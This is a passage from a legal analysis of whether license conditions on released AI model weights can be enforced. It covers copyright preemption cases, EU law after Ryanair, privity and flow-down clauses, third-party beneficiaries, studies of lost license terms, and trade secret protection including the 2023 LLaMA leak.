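| Ninth | Mostly favorable to contract claims, but disputed | *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011) |

Henderson and Lemley say that the Ninth Circuit "perhaps" belongs with the Second and Sixth. Guy Rub, a law professor who has studied these cases for years, places it with the circuits that usually reject preemption. His guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, refers to many Ninth Circuit rulings that rejected express preemption of contract claims. *Montz* involved a promise to pay for an idea, and even the stricter circuits usually enforce promises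 to pay. A developer that gives its weights away has no such promise to rely on.

The split gives a developer a reason to choose its court carefully. Meta's Llama licenses send disputes to California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. If a license named the federal courts in Chicago instead, they would apply *ProCD*, while those in New York would apply the Second Circuit's rule. Choosing Illinois law without an Illinois court would achieve little, because preemption is a question of federal law.

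### *X Corp. v. Bright Data* and conflict preemption

Bright Data collects public data from websites and sells both the data and tools for collecting it. X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, sued it for breaching terms that banned scraping (automated copying from web pages). Under the same terms, users owned their posts and gave X only a non-exclusive license. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). He accepted that a contract right might not be equivalent to copyright, but held that X's claims over copying and selling data conflicted with the Copyright Act in three ways.

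First, X could stop people from copying posts that its users owned and had licensed to X so that others could see and share them. Second, X's terms would eliminate fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, because anyone who wanted to copy posts would have to pay X. Third, X would gain control over material that Congress had left free for everyone to use, such as user names, likes and very short comments.

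Alsup did not rule out enforcing other contracts. He said he was concerned with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not a negotiated agreement between two sophisticated parties. He also said that a state-law claim can survive if it protects a substantial interest that copyright law does not deal with, such as users' privacy. X's claim did not qualify because X was willing to let anyone copy the posts for a fee.

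X filed a new complaint, now alleging that scrapers used fake accounts and caused server failures. In November 2024, in a second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup allowed X's claims about access to its servers to go ahead because of these allegations, but still rejected its claims about copying. This distinction does little to help a developer of released weights, because the user accesses the developer's servers once, to download the file, and any misuse happens later on the user's own machine.

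Rub welcomed Alsup's reasoning but described the case as one of very few to apply conflict preemption to a contract. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) described the decision as arguably a significant departure from many years of case law built on the extra-element test. The decision is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other judges, even in the same district.

### Reddit's suit against Anthropic

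Another judge of the same court reached a result more favorable to contracts. Reddit had sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic scraped Reddit posts to train its Claude models. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's five state-law claims were really copyright claims. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court.

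Crowell's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) reports that Judge Thompson found an extra element in each claim. Reddit's user agreement restricted scraping for commercial use, and she held that this obligation went beyond what copyright protects. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes her on "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access". Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) reports that she also found Anthropic bound by the agreement and cited 100,000 alleged bot visits.

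The reference to purpose is useful to developers, because a safety condition usually restricts what people can use a model for. But the ruling decided only which court should hear the case. A conflict with federal law is normally just a defense, which does not move a case into federal court, so Thompson did not need to decide whether Alsup was right about conflict preemption. Anthropic can probably still argue preemption in the state court.

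Preemption affects only state law, so plaintiffs can avoid it by suing under a federal statute. In Reddit's separate suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, the court let Reddit proceed with federal claims over the circumvention of technical barriers, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

### Three safety conditions under both tests

Suppose that a license for released weights contains these three clauses, and that a user clicked to accept them:

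> 1. You must not use the Model to break into or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission.
> 2. You must not remove or weaken the Model's safeguards.
> 3. You must not give the Model to anyone except under these terms.

Under section 301, a court would first decide whether weights fall within the subject matter of copyright. A developer would want them to fall outside it, because section 301 leaves states free to protect anything that does. The developer could argue that numbers produced by an automatic process are not works of authorship of any kind. The Eleventh Circuit accepted a similar argument about ideas in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), a decision that Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will ignore. The argument would probably fail in the Second and Ninth Circuits, which require only that the material fit broadly into one of copyright's categories. Weights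 resemble a computer program closely enough that a court could easily find that they fit. Most of the dispute would then be about whether the developer's contract rights are equivalent to copyright.

A clause that bans using the model for cyberattacks should survive section 301, even in the Second and Sixth Circuits, because breaking into a computer does not infringe anyone's copyright in the model. The user does copy the weights into memory to run them, but the clause permits that copying and forbids only the attack. The clause should also survive conflict preemption, since everyone remains free to copy, study, change and share the weights. States also have an interest in preventing computer crime, which copyright law does not deal with.

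**The ban on removing safeguards** is harder to classify because users can break it in several ways. A user who retrains a model until it stops refusing harmful requests has adapted it, and adaptation is one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. The developer would argue that it objects only to changes meant to make the model dangerous. In the Second Circuit, that might add only a requirement of intent, which does not count as an extra element. A user who runs the original weights and switches off a separate content filter has not adapted anything, so copyright law seems much less likely to override a claim against that user.

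Conflict preemption is a greater risk for a ban on removing safeguards than for the ban on cyberattacks. Researchers remove safeguards to find out how easily others could do so, and the ban would stop them too. Even if copyright protected the weights, fair use might allow this research. A developer can reduce both problems by requiring public services to run a named filter instead, and by exempting security research. Copyright doesn't give anyone the right to require a filter, and the exemption removes the strongest example of harm to the public.

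**The ban on redistribution without the terms.** Distribution is an exclusive right, and the Sixth Circuit in *Wrench* listed a promise not to distribute among those that section 301 overrides. The developer's best reply is that users may distribute the model freely if they do something extra, namely attach the terms. An open-source software case gives this reply some support. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio under the GPL, a license that requires distributors of software to provide its source code. As Meeker (2024) explains in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, the nonprofit sued only for breach of contract and asked for an order to release the code. Vizio argued preemption to try to move the case to federal court, and lost.

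A developer could likewise ask a court to make a distributor attach the safety conditions, but it would more often want the distribution to stop, which is the remedy a copyright owner would seek. Meeker also thought that Alsup's reasoning might give Vizio grounds for appeal. The conflict is greater for weights than for GPL software because weights, unlike the software, are probably not protected by copyright.

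The redistribution clause also undermines the distinction Easterbrook relied on in *ProCD*. He thought contracts were harmless to the public domain because people outside the contract could still do as they pleased. A clause that makes every recipient bind the next one is meant to bind everyone who receives the weights. Courts that follow *ProCD* would probably still enforce it against someone who clicked to accept it, but a court applying conflict preemption could reasonably see it as a private copyright over material that copyright doesn't protect.

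If copyright did protect weights, the three clauses would rank in almost the opposite order under the rule in *MDY v. Blizzard*. The redistribution clause would be the easiest to enforce through an infringement suit, and the ban on cyberattacks the hardest. A contract claim, by contrast, is more likely to survive preemption when the clause has nothing to do with a copyright owner's exclusive rights. A drafter should therefore put each prohibited use in its own clause and provide that the rest of the license stands if one clause fails. Otherwise a defendant could argue that an unenforceable ban on sharing also invalidates the ban on attacks.

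### Harmful uses and competing uses

Henderson and Lemley draw a similar line between responsible-use terms, which forbid harmful conduct such as fraud or impersonation, and anticompetitive terms, which forbid things like using a model's outputs to train a rival model. They expect the anticompetitive terms to fail more often and compare them to *Genius*. In both situations, a company tries to use a contract to control who copies text it does not own and what they make from it. They also see an "uncomfortable asymmetry" in letting AI companies train on other people's work under fair use while they forbid others to learn from their models.

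Henderson and Lemley base their argument for responsible-use terms partly on cases about people's control over their own image. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company put a photograph of surfers in its catalog and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. The Ninth Circuit allowed the surfers' claim because the company had gone well beyond republishing the photograph. Henderson and Lemley reason that a developer could likewise sue over what someone does with a model without claiming a right to stop copying. In their example, a group uses ChatGPT to write replies to real people in a disinformation campaign. OpenAI would be suing over the deception, even though the group copies text at every stage.

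They are less confident about conflict preemption. Responsible-use terms could still create what they call a private copyright law for models, although they think courts should treat most of these terms like the privacy claims that Alsup was willing to allow. They also warn that the label is not enough. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened in its terms to recover money from users who infringed other people's intellectual property. A contract claim for infringing someone else's copyright is very close to the claims that failed in *Genius* and *X Corp.*

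Alsup's second order tests their argument, because X had by then added safety reasons. X alleged that it took care not to sell data to bad people, that Bright Data seemed willing to sell to anyone, and that buyers could use the data for spam and misleading advertisements. Alsup took these allegations as true and still rejected the copying claims. He wrote that they were reasons to bring claims about those harms, which X's suit did not target.

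By that reasoning, a developer that sues a user over a cyberattack and asks for an order against further attacks is in a good position, because its claim is based on the harm. A developer that cites the risk of cyberattacks to stop a competitor from hosting its model is in roughly the same position as X. The defendant would look for signs of a commercial motive, such as an offer to waive the safety conditions for a fee. Llama's license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and a defendant would mention that clause, even though it does not waive the ban on harmful uses.

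Only part of Alsup's reasoning applies to weights. His first objection was that X had taken control of its users' copyrights, but a developer that restricts its own weights is not usually taking control of anyone else's copyrights. His second objection, about fair use, is less relevant when there is no copyright for fair use to limit, although the restrictions do affect research. His third objection, about material that Congress left free to use, applies most directly.

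A developer can answer that argument with *Goldstein v. California* (1973), in which the Supreme Court upheld a state law against copying sound recordings that federal copyright did not then protect, because Congress had not addressed the subject. Congress has likewise never decided whether people should be free to copy model weights. But it did deliberately exclude systems and methods of operation from copyright, and a user would argue that a weight file is one of these. Neither side has a clearly better argument for the weights as a whole. The ban on cyberattacks is safer because it does not depend on who wins this dispute.

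Some developers may prefer not to litigate whether copyright law preempts their licenses. Henderson and Lemley note that companies that scrape the web for training data benefit from a broad preemption defense when websites sue them, but would have to argue for a narrow one to enforce their own licenses. For example, if a court had accepted Anthropic's preemption argument against Reddit, many AI licenses would have become harder to enforce.

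### The European position after *Ryanair*

EU law is more favorable to the developer. PR Aviation ran a website for comparing and booking low-cost flights, and it took some of its flight data from Ryanair's site. Ryanair required visitors to its site to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction of data for commercial purposes. It sued in the Netherlands, and the Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the 1996 Database Directive limited what such terms could forbid.

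The directive gives lawful users of a protected database certain rights and voids any contract term that removes them. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (C-30/14, January 2015), the court held that these limits do not apply to a database that neither copyright nor the EU's separate database right protects. The directive therefore did not prevent Ryanair from restricting such a database by contract, subject to national law. Oddly, this means a company can restrict an unprotected database more tightly than a protected one. The court saw less of a problem, since the maker of a protected database gets rights automatically, without having to persuade anyone to sign a contract.

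For weights, the ruling removes the objection that would be strongest in New York. A European user can't escape a safety condition by arguing that the directive reserves unprotected material for the public. The same is true if weights are not a database, because the directive then doesn't apply to them. If weights turned out to be a protected database, lawful users would gain a right to extract insubstantial parts for any purpose. That would hardly weaken the conditions, because a few numbers from a model are useless, and the developer would also have a property right to enforce.

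In *Ryanair*, the court interpreted only one directive. If a court classified weights as a protected computer program, a different directive, the EU's Software Directive, would void any term that stopped a lawful user from observing and testing how the program works, which could affect a broad ban on safety research. The ruling left in place national contract law, competition law and the rules on unfair consumer terms. The decision still applies in English courts because it predates Brexit, so a developer can rely on it there unless a higher court or Parliament changes the rule.

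## Binding people who got the weights from someone else

A contract that survives preemption still normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Lawyers call the relationship between those people privity. This severely limits a developer of released weights, because people copy the weights from each other and most never deal with the developer.

### Where privity ends

Suppose a developer requires people to accept its terms before downloading a model. The terms forbid using the model for cyberattacks and require anyone who shares it to pass the terms on. Four people then handle the model or something built from it.

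| Person | What they do | Contract with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Clicks to accept the terms, downloads the weights and gives a colleague a copy | Yes |
| Re-uploader | The colleague, who posts the copy on an open page without the terms | No |
| Fine-tuner | A startup that downloads the copy, trains the model to write attack code and sells an app that runs on it | No |
| App user | Pays for the app and uses it to break into a hospital's network | No, only with the startup |

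Only the researcher is in privity of contract with the developer. If the re-uploader had taken the files from the official page, they would have clicked to accept the terms too, and the developer could sue them over the open page. The startup and its customer would still not be parties to the contract. The customer never receives the weights, because the app sends each request to the startup's server.

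### How a flow-down clause works

A flow-down clause requires each recipient to impose the same terms on the next one. Meta's Llama licenses require distributors to provide a copy of the agreement. Google's older Gemma terms and the BigScience OpenRAIL-M license go further and require the distributor to include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in its own agreement with the recipient. A copy of the license alone gives the recipient notice at best. A developer that wants to bind the next recipient should require the distributor to get a click or a signature before handing over the files.

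Even if everyone complies, the result is a series of separate contracts. The researcher can sue the re-uploader, the re-uploader can sue the startup, and the startup can sue its customer. The developer can sue only the researcher, and only if the researcher broke a promise.

If the researcher handed over the weights without the terms, the developer has a claim for breach. It can seek damages and an order against further sharing, but neither retrieves copies already in circulation. Henderson and Lemley call such a claim "cold comfort" when the first user is an individual or a small business.

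The developer is in a worse position if the researcher followed the terms. Suppose the researcher made the colleague sign the terms, and the colleague then posted the weights without the terms. The developer can't sue the researcher, who kept every promise, and it has no contract with the colleague. The researcher could sue the colleague, but has little reason to pay for a lawsuit that mainly benefits the developer.

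A developer could try to make the researcher liable for whatever later recipients do, but few universities or companies would accept unlimited liability for what strangers do. A more realistic term would require the researcher to transfer any claim against the colleague to the developer on request. Courts generally allow people to transfer contract claims, and the developer could then sue the colleague in the researcher's place.

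The clause must also cover altered models. Some licenses refer to "derivative works", which is a copyright term, and a defendant could argue that uncopyrightable weights have no derivative works. Chae and colleagues also point out that models can have much more varied derivatives than ordinary software. These include fine-tuned models, outputs, and distilled models, which are trained on those outputs to imitate the original. A license should instead name the technical acts it covers, such as fine-tuning, merging, compressing and distilling. Proving that a particular model came from the developer's weights is a separate problem.

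Some models carry two sets of terms. Chae and colleagues report that DeepSeek's distilled models are subject to both the permissive MIT license and the license of the base model. A startup that reads only the MIT license would miss any use restrictions in the other.

### Why open-source software does not need a chain of contracts

Under version 2 of the GPL, the license that covers the Linux kernel, anyone who receives a redistributed copy of the program "automatically receives a license from the original licensor". The permission comes directly from the copyright owner, however many people have passed the program along. Someone who receives a copy with the license stripped out still needs that permission to modify or distribute the program.

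Copying the GPL's sentence into a model license would achieve little, because people who receive uncopyrighted weights don't need the developer's permission. Henderson and Lemley say the threat of withdrawing permission makes open-source terms enforceable, and they think this threat probably won't work for weights.

### Enforcing a contract between other people

A third-party beneficiary is someone outside a contract who can enforce it because the parties made it partly for that person's benefit. The California Supreme Court set out the state's test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019). The outsider must show that:

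- it would in fact benefit from the contract;
- giving it that benefit was a motivating purpose of the people who made the contract; and
- letting it sue would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations.

English law offers a simpler route through the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which lets someone who isn't a party to a contract enforce one of its terms if the contract expressly says they can and identifies them by name, class or description.

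A developer can prepare for both tests by requiring each distributor to name it as a beneficiary:

> Before you give anyone the Model, or a model made from it, you must obtain their agreement to these terms. Their agreement must state that [Developer] may enforce it directly.

If the researcher, the re-uploader and the startup all followed this clause, the developer could sue any of them directly. This is the most promising way around privity for weights, and the clause can be written in two sentences. The contract would make the developer's purpose clear, and nobody who signed it could be surprised when the developer sued.

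The doctrine lets an outsider enforce a promise only against someone who made it. In the example, the re-uploader posted the weights without terms, so the startup made no promise that the developer could enforce. The clause therefore works only as long as distributors follow it. It would, however, give the developer a direct claim against the first distributor who signed it and then ignored it.

#### *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*

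Outsiders might also be able to enforce the promises a downloader makes to the developer. The Software Freedom Conservancy is testing the same argument for software in its GPL suit against Vizio. The nonprofit bought a Vizio television in 2018 and asked for the source code, though it had not written the Linux code in the television. It argues that Vizio entered a contract with Linux's developers by using their software, and that buyers have rights under that contract.

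The case has moved slowly since the nonprofit sued in October 2021. A federal court sent it back to California state court in May 2022, according to LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022). In December 2023 the state court held that the Copyright Act did not preempt the contract claim. It also refused Vizio's request to resolve the beneficiary question without a trial, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

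The nonprofit, Software Freedom Conservancy, also argues that it has a direct contract with Vizio, a claim that doesn't depend on its being a beneficiary. A menu on Vizio's televisions allegedly offered the source code on request, and one of the nonprofit's employees asked for it through customer support. The nonprofit's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* reported that the judge was inclined to find a direct contract on this basis and to reject the beneficiary argument, mostly on procedural grounds. That ruling wasn't final, and in February 2026 the judge sent both arguments to trial. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that the judge considered the beneficiary issue unsettled, partly because the evidence about the license's intent and scope was in dispute. The parties also disagreed about who made the request for source code and when.

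PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gave August 10, 2026 as the jury trial date. No verdict appears to have been reported by early December, so the case can't yet be taken to establish that outsiders can enforce a license. Even a win for the nonprofit in the trial court wouldn't bind other courts.

For safety conditions, the equivalent of the television buyer is a victim. Suppose the researcher, who did accept the terms, had attacked the hospital. The hospital could argue that the ban on cyberattacks exists to protect organizations like itself. The researcher would reply that the developer wanted the ban to protect its own reputation, and that nobody who accepts a model license expects to be sued by strangers. The developer could answer this objection by naming victims as beneficiaries in the license, but cautious companies might then refuse to accept it. The hospital would gain little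 from a right to enforce the license, since it can already sue an attacker under tort law and computer crime statutes. That right would matter more for legal conduct that the license forbids.

Baker Botts reports that in a separate Vizio ruling, from December 2025, the judge read version 2 of the GPL as requiring Vizio to share code, but not requiring it to let owners reinstall modified code on their televisions. The nonprofit says it never claimed that devices must keep working after such changes. A beneficiary can enforce only what the contract promises, so a clause that refers vaguely to responsible use would give a victim very little to enforce.

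A developer can make a new contract directly with the startup by offering something it wants, such as technical support, early access to the next version or permission to use the developer's trademark, in return for accepting the safety conditions. This works with companies that want a good relationship with the developer, but the startup in the example probably doesn't want one.

### Interference with the developer's contracts

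Someone who never agreed to the terms can still be liable for causing another person to break them. To win a claim for inducing breach of contract in California, the developer must prove:

1. a valid contract between itself and someone else;
2. the defendant's knowledge of that contract;
3. an intentional act designed to make the other person break it;
4. an actual breach; and
5. resulting loss.

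New York's test is similar, but courts there also consider whether the defendant had a justification. The developer doesn't need to show that the defendant accepted any terms, which makes this tort attractive against people who got the weights from someone else.

It fits best when someone asks a licensed user to break the license. Suppose the startup had written to the researcher, "I know you're supposed to attach the terms, but please send me the weights without them." If the researcher complied, the developer could easily prove everything except loss, which is hard to measure for a model it gives away. A criminal group that pays a licensed user to run a cyberattack with the model could also be liable if it knows of the license.

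The startup in the example found the weights on an open page after the researcher and the re-uploader had acted, and it didn't cause either of them to do anything. Its own misuse isn't a breach because it made no promise. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, states that merely making a deal with someone while knowing that it conflicts with their other contract does not amount to inducing a breach. A warning letter from the developer would therefore prove that the startup now knew of the contract, but it wouldn't make the startup liable for what it had already done. The letter would be more useful against a website that regularly asks licensed users for new gated models, because any later request would be clearly intentional.

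Copyright preemption applies to torts as well as contracts. Henderson and Lemley report that courts in generative AI cases have already held that copyright law preempts claims for interference with economic advantage, a tort related to interference with contract. X's failed first complaint against Bright Data also included a claim for interference with contract. The risk of preemption is greatest in the Second Circuit, which doesn't count a defendant's awareness or intent as an extra element that could save a claim. There, a claim that the startup persuaded the researcher to share a file looks like a claim about copying. A claim that someone persuaded the researcher to attack a hospital is less likely to be preempted, for the same reasons as the license's ban on cyberattacks. Other claims that don't depend on an agreement, such as trade secret misappropriation, have their own requirements.

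### Restrictions that run with goods

A promise about land, such as a homeowner's promise to a neighbor not to build above two stories, can bind later owners who never made it. US courts generally enforce such a restriction, which is a kind of servitude, against a later owner if the original parties intended it to bind successors, it concerns the use of the land, and the later owner had notice of it. Molly Shaffer Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008), which Henderson and Lemley cite for its study of the case law, examines software license terms as a newer version of these restrictions.

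A developer could argue that a safety condition meets the same requirements. The license can state that it binds every later holder of the weights. A ban on cyberattacks concerns how people use the model. The file itself can carry notice of the license, since GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, has a metadata field for it. According to Henderson and Lemley, courts that have accepted "covenants running with the software" were generally dealing with terms that were attached to a specific thing and traveled with it. A weight file that contains its license seems to fit that description.

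Courts have been much less willing to enforce servitudes on goods than on land. In the English case *Taddy v. Sterious* (1904), a tobacco manufacturer printed a minimum price on its packets and stated that anyone who accepted the goods agreed to it. A retailer that knew of the notice bought packets from a wholesaler and sold them for less. The court ruled for the retailer because conditions of this kind don't pass with goods to later buyers. Notice alone didn't bind the retailer, and a metadata field could give a startup about as much notice as the packets gave the retailer.

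US law is no more encouraging. Lexmark sold discounted printer cartridges to customers who promised to use them once and not pass on the empties. Impression Products bought the empties, refilled them and resold them. The Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge had ended when Lexmark sold it. Lexmark might still enforce its contracts with its customers, but it couldn't use patent law to stop Impression Products. If a patent owner can't impose conditions on later buyers of its own cartridges, a developer with no intellectual property in its weights is unlikely to be able to bind people who got them from someone else.

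Weights also lack a physical object for the restriction to follow. A sold cartridge moves from one owner to the next, but when the startup downloads the model, it makes a new copy on its own disk while the researcher and the re-uploader keep theirs. Henderson and Lemley conclude that there is probably no intellectual or physical property a developer could attach a covenant to. A covenant is the least likely of the three ways around privity to succeed, although it is the only one that would bind a stranger who merely obtained the model.

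### How often license terms get lost

Any method that relies on flow-down or notice fails if distributors don't pass the terms on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often license terms survive as people build models from datasets and applications from models. They collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, up to April 22, 2025. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python programs that named any of 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They analyzed each program's structure to check that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment, which left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They scanned the license files in those repositories and compared them with the models' licenses.

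In 35.5 percent of the links from a model to an application, the application had a permissive license and the model had a more restrictive one. The restrictions included bans on commercial use and requirements to share changes on the same terms. AI-specific licenses with use restrictions matter most for safety conditions, and only 0.4 percent of applications built on models with these licenses kept the same type of license. The share was 6.7 percent for non-commercial licenses and 91.9 percent for permissive ones.

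The 99.6 percent figure doesn't show how many applications using restricted models broke a license. A repository's license normally covers the programmer's own code. Many of these programs download the model from Hugging Face when run, so the repository needn't contain any weights. Its owner can license the code under MIT while the model stays under Llama's terms, and a user who needs a gated model still has to accept its terms. Jewitt and colleagues treat the absence of the original terms as a conflict because AI licenses commonly require applications to include them. Whether that requirement applies to a program that only points to the model depends on the license's wording, and the researchers say they aren't offering a definitive legal interpretation.

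The 2025 figures show that someone who reads an application's license files will rarely learn that its model has use restrictions, so a developer would find it hard to argue that the application's users had notice of them. The sample leaves out private code, programs in other languages and less popular models, so the rates may differ for commercial products.

The same team later checked whether repositories included the text of their licenses. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. They included only models with at least one like, the ancestors of those models, and applications with at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a like. They audited the 28,724 chains in which all three parts had a permissive license, using software that counted a license as present if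 it found at least 90 percent of the text.

| What the audit checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Models that included the license text | 4.2% |
| Models that included both the license text and a copyright notice | 3.2% |
| Applications that included both for their own code | 74.2% |
| Applications that kept the notice of a model that had both | 5.75% |

This audit did not cover use restrictions, so its rates are only indirect evidence about safety conditions. But permissive licenses require very little of a distributor, mainly that it copy the license text and a notice, while a flow-down clause also requires it to get the next person's agreement. Distributors might take more care with a license that looks strict, but the 0.4 percent figure from the earlier study gives little reason to expect this.

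The audit also found that license terms are often missing from the model's own page, before anyone has redistributed it. Among major organizations on Hugging Face, only 1.5 percent of models and datasets had both the license text and a copyright notice. Most publishers only select a license label, so anyone who re-uploads the model has no license text to pass on. The much higher rate for applications suggests that the omission is a habit of the platform's users and that publishers could fix it by including the full license with the weights.

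Jewitt and colleagues warn that missing license texts expose later users to copyright suits, which is a fair concern for code and many datasets. But copyright probably doesn't protect weights, so a missing text is more likely to help the user, who can say that they never saw the conditions. If whoever removed the text had promised to keep it, its absence might also be evidence of a breach.

Neither study recorded who had accepted a model's terms, and a contract claim depends on that. A developer can check this for its own model by comparing the accounts that re-upload it with its records of who clicked to accept. It can sue re-uploaders who accepted the terms and then left them out for breach of contract. It will usually need a legal basis other than contract to sue re-uploaders who aren't in its records.

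## Limited release under trade secret and unfair competition law

Trade secret law can apply to people who never agreed to any terms. Someone who obtains a leaked model, and knows or should know that it leaked, can be liable to the developer for using it. The developer has this claim only while the model stays secret, so releasing it publicly ends the claim. China and Japan also have unfair competition rules that can protect a model that isn't secret, mostly against business rivals and people who obtained it dishonestly.

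### What makes a model a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the information must not be generally known, its holder must gain economic value from its secrecy, and the holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Information that others can readily ascertain doesn't qualify. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has much the same requirements. Under the directive, information doesn't qualify if it is generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, which for weights means AI developers and researchers.

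Unreleased weights should easily meet trade secret law's requirement that information have economic value because it is secret. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a competitor that steals a trained model can run it at negligible marginal cost, so keeping it secret is clearly valuable. Even weights that a developer withholds only because it fears misuse meet this requirement if a rival would pay for them.

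A public download ends trade secret protection for the weights because anyone can then get them, even if the license calls the file confidential. A page that gives the file to everyone who clicks to accept a license offers hardly more protection, particularly if the license lets users redistribute the model, as Llama's does, because those users have no duty to keep it secret. Closing the page later doesn't restore the protection. The developer's training data and training code can remain secret if it hasn't published them.

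### Releases that can stay secret

US courts set no maximum number of recipients of a trade secret. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal court in California considered Church of Scientology texts that thousands of members had read. The judge saw no reason why that alone should end their secrecy, since every reader had a duty to keep them confidential. The church stored the texts in locked cabinets at a few sites, logged them, attached electronic sensors to them and checked readers' photo identification. The judge accepted these precautions as reasonable but refused an injunction on the trade secret claim, partly because others had already posted some of the material online.

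Sharing weights with a few recipients without confidentiality terms can weaken a trade secret claim more than sharing them with thousands who are bound by such terms. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), a software company had let the airline Lufthansa decide who could use its program. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's trade secret claim because the company hadn't alleged that Lufthansa or the other users had to keep the program confidential. A developer that gives weights to a university should therefore require the university to bind each person who gets access to them to confidentiality terms.

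Vetted researchers usually want to publish, so their agreement should let them report their findings without sharing the weights. It can also list the machines that may hold the files and require the researchers to delete them when the work ends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends giving access only to people who need it and only for as long as they need it, with security keys and a team that watches for unusual use. The paper is about a developer's own staff, but the same precautions with outsiders would help show a court that the developer took care to protect the weights. US law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime. An agreement with an individual contractor or consultant has to mention this protection, or the developer can't recover extra damages or legal fees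 from that person under the Act.

Deployment on customers' machines is riskier. Companies run models on rented processors and in shared data centers, and *CloakLM* notes that the same weights stay in place for millions of requests, which gives an attacker time. A developer can encrypt the weights, limit who may administer the machine and give each customer a slightly different copy so it can trace a leak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes building protection into the hardware. Courts require only reasonable measures, but a developer that left an unencrypted file on a customer's disk with no confidentiality terms would have a weak case. Even a good agreement may not prevent a leak. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

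### Safety conditions on a secret model

The US Act covers someone who uses a secret without consent after getting it under a duty to keep it secret "or limit the use" of it. The EU directive likewise makes it unlawful to use a secret in breach of a contractual duty that limits its use. Neither requires the user to be a competitor.

If a researcher receives confidential weights solely to test them for dangerous abilities and then uses them to send fraudulent emails, the developer can sue for breach of contract. It also has a trade secret claim, because it consented only to testing. The trade secret claim is federal, so copyright law does not preempt it. A court can order the researcher to stop, award the developer its losses or the researcher's gains, and add up to twice that amount if the misuse was willful and malicious. That injunction is likely to matter most, because the fraud harms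 the victims of the emails and the developer itself may lose almost nothing.

A trade secret claim is weaker against someone who only sends prompts to a model on another company's server. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court held that running a finished program doesn't "use" its secret source code, and compared this to eating a pie without having the recipe. People who run the weights themselves have the secret, but an app's customers probably don't.

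### Leaked copies and the LLaMA leak

The US Act makes a person liable for using or disclosing a secret if they knew or had reason to know that it came through someone who stole it or broke a duty of confidence. In *Data General v. Grumman* (1994), the First Circuit upheld a verdict against Grumman, a computer repair company that had obtained Data General's diagnostic software. Grumman had no contract with Data General covering the software, but it knew that its suppliers were breaking their own confidentiality obligations.

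A warning letter is more useful under trade secret law than in a claim for interference with contract, because it can make later use unlawful. A startup that innocently obtained leaked weights in March and received convincing proof of the leak in April could be liable for running them in May if the weights were still secret. If ordering an innocent recipient to stop would cause disproportionate harm, EU courts can let it pay compensation instead.

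Trade secret protection ends once enough people have the weights. Meta announced its first LLaMA large language model on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. By March 10 a programmer had published software for running the model on a laptop. Meta sent takedown requests, but it doesn't appear to have sued anyone for trade secret theft. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its model terms.

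Meta's strongest legal claim over the LLaMA leak would have been against the leaker, if that person could be found and had a duty to keep the weights confidential. People who downloaded the weights from 4chan in the first hours probably had reason to know that they had leaked. Those who downloaded them a month later could have relied on *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), in which a federal court in Virginia held that merely downloading a secret from the internet isn't misappropriation. The court considered the material in that case effectively public after ten days online.

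Weights may remain a trade secret after a short leak. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court accepted that a secret could survive an internet posting that was obscure, brief or otherwise limited. But the association lost its preliminary injunction because the code for unlocking DVDs had spread too widely. A developer therefore has days at most to get copies removed. In extraordinary circumstances, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court order a seizure without warning the defendant. This could help if the weights are still on one person's drive, but not if hundreds of strangers are sharing them.

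The original leaker can't escape damages by arguing that the secret is now public. EU law also lets a court keep an order in force against the person responsible for ending the secrecy, but the order doesn't affect copies held by others.

### Reverse engineering

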